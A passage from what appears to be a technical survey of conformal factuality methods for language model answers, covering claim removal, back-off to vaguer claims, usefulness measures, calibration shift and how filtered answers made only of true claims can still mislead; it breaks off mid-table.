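Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem covers making claims vaguer as well as removing them, because its proof only ranks the safe thresholds recorded for the calibration responses and doesn't depend on how the text changes from one threshold to the next. If a series of increasingly vague versions is badly written and goes from a true version to a false one, the recorded threshold rises and the filter becomes stricter, but the guarantee still holds.

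Back-off can require a higher threshold than removal. Removal eliminates a false claim once the threshold passes its score, but back-off may replace it with a vaguer claim that is also false and has a higher score. Suppose the false claim that set the .78 threshold was that a Canadian was born in Chicago, and that "born in the United States" scores .90. That response then needs a threshold of .90 under back-off instead of .78, so the threshold rises to .90 for every user and Earhart's birth year becomes "the 1890s".

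With the same claims and scores, the threshold for back-off cannot be lower than the threshold for removal. Only experiments can show whether readers end up with more information.

### Answers at several levels of detail

Work on short answers gave the first evidence that a model's wrong answer often contains a less specific fact that is correct. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. It answered 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. The year was right each time, but an ordinary test would have marked all three answers wrong.

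One test has 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for an actor's birthplace. A model's answer counts as accurate if it matches any of them. It also gets an informativeness score of exp(−λ(*i*−1)), where *i* is the position of the matching answer and λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers get vaguer.

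Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG) samples several answers and has a model state the most specific thing they agree on, which for Bils is "1958". Giving credit for coarser answers raised measured accuracy by about five percentage points for ordinary answers and by nearly 20 for DRAG.

DRAG also did better than methods that let the model say "I don't know". With Google's PaLM 2-M, half of the ordinary answers were wrong. Both approaches reduced this to 35–37%, but DRAG abstained on only 7% of questions, compared with 20% for the other methods. DRAG gave a correct but coarser answer to 20% of questions, compared with 5% for the others.

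Exact answers became much less accurate for obscure people and places, while the accuracy of coarser answers levelled off. This suggests that models know something about obscure subjects, though Yona and colleagues warn that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian.

### Replacing doubtful claims in long answers

DRAG has no guarantee, and a long answer contains too many facts to aggregate at once. Goren and colleagues apply back-off to each claim separately. Their system has four stages, all carried out by the model that wrote the answer:

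1. The model answers the prompt.
2. It splits the answer into claims.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a ladder of vaguer versions, rates those too, and selects the most specific version above the threshold. If none qualifies, it drops the claim.
4. It merges the selected versions into running text.

The instructions for the third stage include a sample ladder from "March 3, 1920" through "March 1920", "1920" and "1920s" to "20th century". When the model rates the vaguer versions, its input includes its confidence in the original claim and an instruction that a more general claim should score higher.

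The extra calls take time. On ten biographies, the open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 281 seconds with this system, compared with 109 for an ordinary answer.

### Measuring the information in a claim

Counting the surviving claims would make back-off look better than it is, because "born in the nineteenth century" would count as much as a full date. Goren and colleagues instead measure how far a claim narrows down who or what it could describe. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all entities of the same type and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the set of those that fit claim *c*, its information is

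$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which listed 12,352,844 people when queried. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information. A claim that fits everyone, such as "is a person", scores zero.

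Wikidata's coverage is uneven. For 500 claims, an AI agent with web access estimated the counts independently. Scores based on its estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the scores based on Wikidata and differed from them by 0.135 on average. That is more than the difference in score between London and England, so the measure is better suited to averages over many claims than to a single replacement.

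The score also measures rarity rather than usefulness. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, "born on 24 July" scores about 0.36, which is higher than "born in England", but most readers would probably rather know the country.

### Does back-off beat removal?

To compare the methods, Goren and colleagues vary the threshold and plot two quantities. Coverage is the total information in the edited answer divided by the total in the original. Risk is the share of claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The area under this risk–coverage curve is

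$$\text{AURC}=\int R(\phi)\,d\phi ,$$

where *R*(φ) is the risk at coverage φ. A smaller area means fewer false claims for the same amount of information. The comparison uses only the range of coverage that both methods reach.

Across five models, the area was on average 20.7% smaller with back-off than with removal on the FActScore biographies, and 13.2% smaller on LongFact. It was smaller for every model on both datasets, with the largest reduction, 35.6%, on GPT-5.2's biographies. The researchers also repeated one of the ten tests using token probabilities instead of stated confidence, and back-off's advantage barely changed.

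Most of the benefit over removal seems to come from rewording claims at all, rather than from the ladder itself. The ladder's area was only 7.1% smaller on biographies and 8.3% smaller on LongFact than that of a version in which the model freely rewrote each doubtful claim. DRAG, adapted to long answers, did much worse, with risk 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact at the same coverage.

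Measuring errors per claim may also make back-off look better than removal. Suppose an answer has ten claims, of which two are false but confidently stated and four are true but doubtful. Removing the doubtful claims leaves two false claims out of six, or 33%. Making them vaguer leaves two out of ten, or 20%, although the reader sees the same two false claims. Both answers would fail a guarantee that covers the whole response, so the curves don't show how much back-off would help a provider that promises responses without any false claims.

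### Do readers prefer the vaguer answers?

Goren and colleagues also compared 100 edited answers with the originals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without knowing which answer had been edited, and was told to weigh correctness and informativeness together. By majority verdict, the edited answer won in 58 pairs, lost in 21, and tied in 21.

The results depended heavily on the model that wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the edited version won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, it won three and lost twelve. In many of those losses, the judges found the two answers about equally correct, so the edited one had lost detail without a clear gain in correctness.

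GPT-5.2 was also the model whose biographies gained most from back-off over removal. The two results are compatible because the preference test compares edited answers with unedited ones, and back-off can be better than removal even when an answer needed little editing. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but it makes sense that editing helps less as models make fewer mistakes.

There is less evidence about human readers. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25. The researchers don't report how many pairs the person decided each way.

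### Short answers with no claims to drop

If the whole answer is "1898", removing the doubtful claim leaves nothing. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, give such answers a factuality guarantee by making them less specific.

One method samples 100 answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and starts with the most common one. It then adds the most similar alternatives until the set accounts for at least a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits everything in the set and, as far as possible, nothing outside it. Suppose 50 of the samples say Earhart was born in 1898, 30 say 1897 and the rest are scattered over other decades. If the chosen share is 75%, the set contains 1898 and 1897, and the answer might become "in the late 1890s".

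Similarity takes priority over frequency because it makes the set easier to describe. If the most common answer about Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.

The share λ is the setting to calibrate. The rewriting model may produce a vaguer claim that doesn't follow from the more specific one, so raising λ can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. The researchers therefore choose λ by hypothesis testing, as Quach and colleagues did for sets of responses. The guarantee is

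$$P\big(R(\lambda)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where *R*(λ) is the share of new questions that get a wrong answer and the probability is over the calibration data.

They tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and on 4,289 search queries from Natural Questions, using half of each dataset for calibration. Accuracy on the other half stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA it was close to the lower limit, so the answers were only slightly vaguer than the target required. When they instead asked the model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and its accuracy didn't match the level they requested.

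This system answers every question, so its error rate is the same over all questions as over answered questions. But an answer as vague as "something" is effectively an abstention.

### True but worthless answers

The grading rules in that experiment accept such answers. "Something" counts as correct when the reference answer is "Lion", and so does "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues chose these rules so that the test wouldn't penalize generality. As a result, a system that answered "something" to every question could satisfy the guarantee at any target.

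The rules also undermine one of the paper's headline comparisons. The paper reports that its small model was more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%, but GPT-4o's score comes from the benchmark's usual grading, which gives no credit for vague answers.

Long answers can become empty in the same way. At a confidence threshold of 98, gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor kept 18% of its information and ended with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The model kept this sentence despite merging instructions to omit vague and uninformative statements. About 17% of the claims in the remaining text were still unsupported, so the answer lost most of its content and was still unreliable.

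A provider that uses back-off therefore needs to report how much information remains as well as the error rate.

### Errors that rewording introduces

A vaguer claim can still be false. Llama 3 8B incorrectly gave Kiev as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. The first rewrite, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong.

The rewriting model can also produce a claim that doesn't follow from the original. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims to match a requested level of confidence. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, the model gave a sensible rewrite at a middle level, "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which the original doesn't imply.

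Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from their ladders by hand and found that 96.2% were less specific than the step before and followed from it. Another 2.6% changed a different part of the claim, and 1.2% didn't follow. Calibration can account for these mistakes if annotators label the reworded claims, because a false rewrite then counts as an error.

Mistakes in the final merge are harder to cover with a guarantee. Language-model judges compared 500 merged answers with about 24,400 selected claims and rated 95.6% of the claims fully preserved and only 46, or 0.19%, distorted. But if each distortion made a claim false and occurred in a different answer, about 9% of the answers would contain an error, close to the 10% that a 90% response-level guarantee allows. The judges also checked only the selected claims, so the count leaves out anything that merging added.

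### Vague wording and stated doubt

A model can also keep the specific claim and express doubt about it, as in "Earhart was probably born in 1898". The aim is then to promise readers accurate probabilities, rather than text that is true with a chosen probability, as in back-off.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define the second aim through what readers do with a text. Someone reads a model's answer and later faces a related question, such as which illness a patient has. Using the text, the reader assigns a probability to each possible answer. In one version of the definition, the model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

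$$P(\text{the reader's top answer is right}\mid\text{the reader gives it probability }\beta)=\beta$$

for every β. Among all the diagnoses to which a doctor assigns 60% after reading such texts, 60% should be correct. A doctor can use such probabilities to weigh the risks of a treatment, which is difficult with a true but vague statement that the patient has an infection.

Llama 2 7B was trained to state its confidence in claims, first by learning from summaries of many paragraphs sampled on each topic. Another model wrote the summaries and based the confidence statements on how often each claim appeared. Llama 2 7B then wrote its own paragraphs and received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer to a question. This reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities are accurate. The trained model was much better calibrated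 than versions trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy, and the result also held for human readers.

These are measured results, with no conformal guarantee for new questions. Calibration also doesn't require many claims to be true. The small model was about as well calibrated as several methods based on GPT-4, although it got far more facts wrong. It could even have been perfectly calibrated by attaching its average accuracy to every claim, but that would be as uninformative as answering "something", because readers couldn't tell which claims to doubt.

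A model can also express uncertainty between options that are all wrong. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, who was born in South Africa, the trained model expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland.

Jiang and colleagues object that expressions of doubt are hard to interpret, since people disagree about what "likely" means, and awkward for other programs to process. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) adds that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in question. "March 1879" shows that the day is in doubt by leaving it out. But a reader who sees a vague answer such as "the late 1890s" can't tell that the model's best guess was 1898, or how much more probable the model rated it than other years.

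In practice, making claims less specific overlaps with stating how confident the model is in them. Band and colleagues found that their calibrated models also made less precise claims, which raised the models' measured accuracy on biographies. A provider could combine the two approaches deliberately and write "born in the late 1890s, probably in 1898". The conformal guarantee would cover "the late 1890s", while the year would have only the weaker assurance that statements marked "probably" are right about as often as readers expect.

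## How much useful content is left after filtering?

An empty answer counts as correct under a response-level guarantee, because it contains no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the calibrated threshold may be so high that outputs become uninformative or even empty.

Empty answers make the success rate look better than it is for people who receive an answer. Suppose 40% of answers are non-empty and 10% of all answers contain an unsupported claim. All of that 10% must be non-empty, so a quarter of non-empty answers contain an unsupported claim. The provider can truthfully advertise a 90% success rate, but the rate is only 75% for readers who receive a non-empty answer.

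As with abstention, the error rate among answers with content is the overall error rate divided by the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers that have content. If the non-empty rate is at most the tolerated error rate α, the guarantee would hold even if every answer with content contained a falsehood.

### Measures of usefulness

Chen and colleagues proposed four measures that empty answers can't inflate. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, and 80 of its unfiltered answers contain enough correct information to answer the question. After filtering, 60 answers have at least one claim left, 54 of those contain only supported claims, and 40 of the 100 still contain enough correct information.

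| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard factuality | Share of all answers with no unsupported claim, counting empty ones as factual | 94% |
| Non-empty rate | Share of answers that keep at least one claim | 60% |
| Factuality among non-empty outputs | Share of non-empty answers with no unsupported claim | 90% |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question | 40% |
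| Conditional sufficient correctness | Sufficient filtered answers divided by sufficient unfiltered answers | 50% |

A non-empty, fully true answer can still be useless. If someone asks where Amelia Earhart was born, the 80% filter from the worked example returns four true claims about her but deletes the one that says she was born in Atchison, so the answer is factual but not sufficient.

Conditional sufficient correctness separates the filter's failures from the model's. It excludes answers that were inadequate before filtering, since a filter can't add the missing information. The conditional figure divides the same count by a smaller number, so it can never be lower than the plain figure, and only the size of the gap between them is informative.

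Sufficiency has weaknesses too. A language model judges it, and an answer that contains a false claim can still pass if the correct part is enough. The standard is also vague for biographies, since nobody has settled how many facts are enough to tell a reader who someone was.

### Usefulness when the reference is available

Chen and colleagues tested filtering on systems that answer from a reference text. They gave the model a reference for every question, so failed searches can't explain poor results. For biographies, the reference was the person's Wikipedia page, and for search queries from Natural Questions, it was a longer passage containing the answer. For mathematics problems, OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano model wrote a summary of the background knowledge required.

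The same model split the answers into claims, labelled them and merged those left after filtering. On 200 biographical claims, its labels matched those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the students matched each other 73.0% of the time. The model's labels are about as good as one person's, but roughly a quarter would change with a different annotator.

At high targets, every scorer kept only a small share of the true claims, and many answers were empty. Since the reference contained what the model needed, each empty answer failed to deliver available information. But filtering didn't cause every insufficient answer. At a 95% target, the gap between conditional and plain sufficiency was wider for mathematics and search queries than for biographies, so more of the insufficient answers to mathematics and search queries were already insufficient before filtering.

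The scorers were either language models, which read the reference and rated each claim, or small entailment models, which estimated whether the reference supports the claim. For the language models, numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging five ratings helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not reliably help. Access to the reference increased the share of true claims that survived filtering, especially at high targets.

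Larger models were not reliably better scorers. Performance improved with size in the Llama family, but Qwen3-0.6B did as well as Qwen3-32B on sufficiency, and gpt-oss-120b had no consistent advantage over gpt-oss-20b.

An entailment model that compares the claim with the whole reference matched or beat the language-model scorers on biographies, but on mathematics those scorers kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. This makes sense because a page of general background can directly support a biographical fact but doesn't contain the intermediate steps of a particular problem.

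Chen and colleagues report a saving in computation of more than 100 times. But by their estimates, processing 2,000 tokens takes about 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations with the entailment model DeBERTa and 1.44 × 10¹³ with gpt-oss-20b, which is only 29 times as many. Averaging five ratings per claim would raise the ratio to about 147. Either way, a provider with a good reference text has little reason to use a large scorer on biographies.

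### Filtering after several searches

Some questions need more than one search because the first result determines what to look for next. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests filtering on a system that runs up to three searches per question. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini each answered 60 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA (whose questions need several documents), Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The paper randomly split each set of 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

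Before filtering, 56–76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and question set. At a 90% target, 89–91% were fully supported, but only 20–60% of the claims survived and 32–78% of the answers had any claims left. At a 95% target, 96–97% of the answers were fully supported, but 4–31% of the claims survived and 10–51% of the answers had any left.

Empty answers can hide a high error rate among the rest, as they did when GPT-4o mini answered Natural Questions. At the 90% target, 90.23% of all answers passed and 31.97% were non-empty. An empty answer has no unsupported claims, so the 9.77% that failed must all have had content. About 31% of the non-empty answers therefore contained an unsupported claim, roughly three times the 10% that the target allows.

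The study reports a lower failure rate among these non-empty answers, 26%, because it averages the rates from each split. This gives a split with three surviving answers as much weight as one with 15. Pooling the answers gives a higher rate because lenient thresholds let through more answers and more errors. The pooled rate is more relevant to someone who has just received an answer.

The next table gives the study's own averages for GPT-4o mini.

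| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty | Natural Questions: fully supported if non-empty | TriviaQA: non-empty | TriviaQA: fully supported if non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| 85% | 46% | 74% | 85% | 86% |
| 90% | 32% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 92.5% | 21% | 73% | 70% | 92% |
| 95% | 10% | 72% | 48% | 95% |

On TriviaQA, a stricter target made answers more reliable. On Natural Questions, raising the target from 85% to 95% made answers much rarer but no more reliable, and nearly all the improvement in the headline rate came from returning nothing. The last row for Natural Questions is imprecise because an average test half had only about three non-empty answers, but the lack of improvement is visible well before that row.

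The scorer probably explains much of this. It rates a claim *c* by finding a document *d* that resembles both the claim and the question *x*:

$$R(c)=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{d}\ \mathrm{sim}(x,d)\,\mathrm{sim}(c,d)\Big).$$

A claim can closely resemble a source that contradicts it, so a scorer based on similarity can easily rank false and correct claims together. For example, the claim that Earhart was born in 1898 resembles a page that gives 1897 almost as closely as the correct claim does.

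### Agents that choose their own searches

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) used the same type of scorer on agents, which decide after each search whether to search again or answer. They again used a budget of three searches and a split of 30 calibration and 30 test questions. When an agent finds a passage with a follow-up query, the passage's relevance score is based on that query instead of the user's question, so a claim can score highly because it fits a search that drifted off topic.

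| Questions | Model | Fully supported, unfiltered | Non-empty at 95% target | Fully supported if non-empty, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 36% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 39% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 17% | 89% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 21% | 91% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 51% | 96% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 60% | 95% |

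These results are better than GPT-4o mini's on Natural Questions, because the surviving answers are more reliable than the unfiltered ones. At a slightly lower target of 92.5%, GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty answer to 67% of the HotpotQA questions, and 92% of those answers were fully supported, which many providers might accept.

However, a more accurate model did not keep more answers after filtering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave fewer flawed answers than the much older Llama model on two of the three sets, yet it had a lower non-empty rate on all three at the 95% target. The comparison is loose because each model split and labelled its own answers. But the result is plausible, since the highest-scoring false claims set the threshold, and a model that seldom errs can still produce a few that closely resemble a retrieved passage.

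With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target requires the ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30th-smallest recorded value, which is the highest, so one badly scored claim can set the threshold for every user. The expected success rate is also 30/31, or 96.8%, so the filter is stricter than the provider asked for. This also affects the September results, where GPT-6 Luna's non-empty rate on HotpotQA fell from 67% to 36% between the 92.5% and 95% targets. A larger calibration set would probably have made that drop smaller.

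### When calibration data differ from use

All these figures come from tests that used calibration and test questions from the same source. If the sources differ, the guarantee may not hold, even though the provider has still lost content to filtering.

Chen and colleagues calibrated filters for several small open models, using either data from the model under test or Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated GPT-4 data. With the GPT-4 data, the share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large for mathematics. Some entailment scorers stayed on target with Qwen3-4B, though they removed many true claims, but they missed the target with Llama 3.2 3B. The two calibration sets also differ in their splitter and in who labelled the claims, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. A provider that uses someone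 else's annotated data would face all these differences together.

Changing how a model runs can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small models and four datasets, with different sampling temperatures and degrees of quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). Even with the same questions, tests with matching settings substantially overstated how reliable the method would be under other settings.

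To simulate a rise in errors, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. They used gpt-5-nano to write plausible replacements, for example by changing a date slightly, and then to check whether a language model might produce each one. They kept only those that passed. As they replaced more claims, the share of error-free answers dropped sharply below the target. For mathematics, replacing 10% was enough to cause a rapid drop.

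The simple scoring model used earlier for claim removal shows why the fall is so steep. Suppose each answer has one false claim, and a threshold of .80 removes it 80% of the time. If answers contain five false claims and the threshold stays the same, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, will be free of errors. Claims chosen for their plausibility should lower that share further, because they tend to score higher. The test is deliberately harsh, but error rates can change this much in practice, as they did between biographies of famous and obscure people in Min and colleagues' study.

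Chen and colleagues then inserted false claims into the calibration answers as well. When the share of inserted claims was 25% in the test answers but only 10% in the calibration answers, the filter missed its target. Raising the calibration share to 25% let the filter meet its target again, but the non-empty rate was much lower, and it fell most for mathematics.

Recalibration raises the threshold but doesn't make the scorer better at telling true claims from false ones, so it meets the target partly by leaving more answers empty. In the simple model, suppose each answer has five true claims. If each also has one false claim, an 80% target needs a threshold of .80, and 99% of answers are non-empty after filtering. If each has five false claims, the target needs a threshold of .96, and only 67% are non-empty. The overall success rate is 80% in both cases because empty answers count as successes,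 but the failure rate among non-empty answers rises from 20% to 30%.

Noh and colleagues saw a similar loss of content when they gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the harder test questions. At a 90% target, the weighting raised the share of error-free answers in their medium-risk group from 82% to 94%, but retention fell from 55% to 27%. They describe retention as comparable overall, which is true of the high-risk group (39% and 38%) but not of the medium-risk group.

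### Would better scorers solve the problem?

Defenders of filtering can reply that these losses reflect poor scorers rather than a flaw in the method. Cherian and colleagues point out that filtering with a perfect score would remove only false claims, while existing scores are "only weakly correlated with the ground truth". Mohri and Hashimoto expected better uncertainty estimates to improve their method, which accepts any scorer.

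Noh and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. Let *p\** be the exact probability that a claim is true given the question and the claim, and let *p̂* be the scorer's estimate. At a fixed threshold, the difference in retention between the two satisfies

$$|R(\hat p)-R(p^*)|\ \le\ C\,\big(E[(\hat p-p^*)^2]\big)^{\beta/(\beta+2)},$$

where *C* is a constant and β is larger when fewer claims have exact probabilities close to the threshold. Better estimates therefore bring retention closer to the ideal, though possibly slowly. If β is 1, halving the mean squared error lowers the bound by only about 21%.

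The experiments support this up to a point. Both teams kept much more text at a 90% target, at least partly by improving their scores. Unlike adaptive levels, their methods didn't require lowering the promised probability. But more text is still lost as the target rises. Noh and colleagues' retention on medical questions was 71% at an 80% target, 50% at 90% and 30% at 95%. For biographies, it was 43%, 25% and 13%.

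The clearest test at very strict targets is in mathematics. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) trained a scorer for solutions in which a step counts only if the steps it depends on are also kept. During training, they replaced the filter's abrupt decisions with smooth approximations so that they could adjust the scorer directly to keep more true steps. They then used the trained scorer in the ordinary filter, so the guarantee still holds.

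In one problem with 12 correct steps, a filter based on how often the model repeats each step deleted all of them, because the solution used a valid technique that the model rarely chose. A filter using the trained scorer kept nine. Across 202 problems, the trained scorer's largest gain came at a 97% target, where it raised the average number of steps kept from 0.73 to 1.76 out of 7.3, an increase of 141%. At 98% and 99%, it rejected everything. More than 81% of the solutions were fully correct before filtering, so even at the 97% target, it deleted three-quarters of the steps to deal with errors in fewer than one in five solutions. The small dataset is partly responsible for these losses, because it contains few flawed solutions from which to estimate a strict threshold.

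A scorer can be right about most claims and still leave little content after filtering, because the few false claims it scores very highly determine the threshold. Hittesdorf and colleagues also trained a standard classifier to predict whether each step was correct, using the same information, and it kept almost nothing at strict targets. This problem may explain why Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger scoring models.

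A filter with a high target would delete most of the text even if its probabilities were exact. Suppose an answer has 25 claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, and the scorer has no information that distinguishes them. If errors are independent, six claims are all true with probability 0.98⁶, or 89%, so a filter with a 90% target can keep only five. It discards the other 20, of which probably 19 or 20 are true. To keep more, the scorer needs information that separates the claims, such as a document that confirms some of them. Chen and colleagues' scorers kept more when they had access to the reference. Vaguer wording could also preserve some of what the filter would delete.

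A better scorer also has to stay better on different kinds of answers. Hittesdorf and colleagues' scorer relies heavily on a step's position in the solution and its links to other steps, and they warn that this may not work as well on solutions that are well structured but wrong. The false claims that Chen and colleagues inserted pose the same difficulty for any scorer that rates a claim by how it looks instead of checking it against evidence.

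## Can an answer made only of true claims mislead?

Mohri and Hashimoto give an example of a filtered answer that contains no false claims but could easily mislead a reader. They asked GPT-4 for a biography of John Estes. GPT-4 listed four men with that name (the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, a Texas politician, an American football player and a screenwriter), got parts of the list wrong, and ended with a warning that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filter, set to an 80% target, removed the warning and kept only claims about the guitarist. The final answer was "Sleepy John Estes was an American blues guitarist, songwriter and vocalist", followed by his years of birth and death.

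Someone looking for the football player would notice the mismatch, but a reader who had only seen the name in a family tree might attribute the guitarist's life to the wrong man. This answer counts as a success under the guarantee because the reference supports every claim in it.

The merging prompt makes this kind of result likely. The model that merges the claims receives the user's request and the retained claims, but not the deleted entries or the warning at the end. Its instructions are to report insufficient knowledge only if no claims survive, so one surviving claim is enough to produce a confident answer.

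### What readers infer from true statements

Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) why people take more from a remark than its words state. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means giving enough information (quantity), saying only what the speaker has reason to believe (quality), keeping to the point (relation), and being clear and orderly (manner). In his best-known example, a teacher's reference for a student applying for a philosophy job mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because a cooperative teacher would otherwise have mentioned the student's philosophical ability.

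Suppose a model writes a letter full of praise for the student's philosophy, and a filter deletes the praise because it gets a low confidence score. The reader will draw the same conclusion, but this time it may be wrong.

Grice called such conclusions implicatures. Unlike entailments, they can be false even when the text is true. The teacher could add "and his philosophy is superb" to the letter without contradicting anything in it. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem concerns entailment, so it doesn't cover what a reader concludes from the absence of a claim.

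Psychologists call deliberately misleading people with true statements "paltering". A filter can leave readers with the same false belief, even though it has no intent to mislead. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on Information Manipulation Theory, an account of human deception with four dimensions that match Grice's categories. According to the theory, people often deceive while staying truthful, by leaving out key facts, changing the subject or being vague.

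Deletion can mislead by removing a caveat, as with John Estes, or by removing a contrast. If an answer says Amelia Earhart's solo Atlantic flight came five years after Charles Lindbergh's, and the filter deletes the part about Lindbergh, the reader may assume she was the first person to fly the Atlantic solo. Readers also tend to treat lists as complete, so a list of a drug's side effects becomes dangerous if the filter deletes a serious one, even though the remaining items are true.

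Another of Mohri and Hashimoto's outputs has smaller faults of this kind. GPT-4's biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar listed four medals and mentioned that polio had affected his left leg. The filtered version says he pursued sport "despite his condition" but doesn't name the condition. It also introduces his 2021 Paralympic bronze with "most notably", although the merging model's input included no other specific medals. The merging step added this ranking, which may be fair but was not in the original answer.

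### Checking for what is missing

A checker that starts from the claims in an answer can't notice a missing claim. *DECOR* works in the other direction. A language model splits the source material into small facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3 (decisive for the reader's conclusion). It then scores how badly the answer distorts each fact on the four dimensions, from 0 for no manipulation to 1 for high manipulation. The overall index is

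$$M=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,m_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight of fact *i* and *mᵢ* is the average of its four scores.

In one example, a college has no placement figures and no partnerships with elite institutions. Its promotional text doesn't mention the lack of partnerships, and it answers a concern about low enrolment by praising the mentoring. Checking the claims in the text might reveal no errors, but starting from the facts about the college and checking whether the text covers them reveals the gaps.

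Averaging the four scores makes the index rather insensitive to pure omission. Suppose the source material for John Estes contains four background facts and one decisive fact, that several people share the name. If an answer omits the decisive fact and handles the others perfectly, the omitted fact scores 1 for quantity and 0 on the other three dimensions, so its *m* is 0.25 and the index is only 0.11. Cai and colleagues also test a variant that takes the highest of the four scores, which would give an index of 0.43.

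*DECOR* reports detecting deception better than five other methods on two benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover situations such as an adviser under pressure to play down a risk, so the results don't show how well the method would work on filtered biographies. The method also needs a defined body of source material. For an open request such as "tell me about John Estes", someone first has to decide which facts an adequate answer should include.

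### Can a guarantee treat misleading answers as errors?

Conformal prediction can control errors other than false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their guarantee holds for any yes-or-no definition of support, whether experts or an automatic checker apply it, as long as an empty output passes. A provider could therefore ask annotators to reject any answer that is false or seriously misleading, and the ranking proof would still apply.

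Judging whether answers mislead would take annotators more work than labeling individual claims. They can normally label each claim once, but whether an answer misleads depends on which claims appear together, so they would have to read the versions produced at different thresholds. A stricter threshold can also make a good answer misleading by deleting a caveat.

It could also remove much of the text that readers see. In the John Estes case, annotators might reject every version except the empty one, and the calibration would then record the highest possible value for that response. In the earlier example with nine calibration responses and an 80% target, the threshold is the eighth-smallest value, so two such responses would make the system return nothing to anyone. A provider would first need a filter that misleads less often, for example by keeping caveats together with the claims they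 qualify.

### Keeping the steps that a conclusion needs

The most developed guarantee of this broader kind is for reasoning, where a true step can be useless if the filter has deleted the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* gives an example in which four points lie on a line and the task is to find the sum of two unknown coordinates, *p* and *q*. GPT-4 wrote the slope in two ways, as −3/2 and as −9/(*p*−2), set them equal and correctly found that *p* is 8. It then made an arithmetic mistake and gave *q* as −16.5 instead of −21.5. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed the mistake, but it also removed the second expression for the slope, so the reader is left with an instruction to set "these" equal and only one of the two expressions.

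Under the paper's stricter definition, a sequence of steps *y₁*, …, *yₙ* is coherently factual if

$$y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\; X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}} \quad\text{for every } i,$$

where *X* is the problem and *C*ₜᵣᵤₑ is the body of knowledge that the solver may assume. Each step must follow from what the reader has already seen. The researchers leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the reader. A professional mathematician can skip algebra that a pupil needs.

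To apply the definition, GPT-4o generates a deducibility graph for each solution, with an arrow from one step to another if the second relies on the first. A step's ancestors are all the steps it relies on, directly or indirectly. The filter first drops the steps that score below the threshold, then goes through the rest in order and drops any step with a missing ancestor.

Suppose the first four steps of the slope problem have these scores:

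| Step | Score | Ordinary filter at .80 | Graph filter at .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
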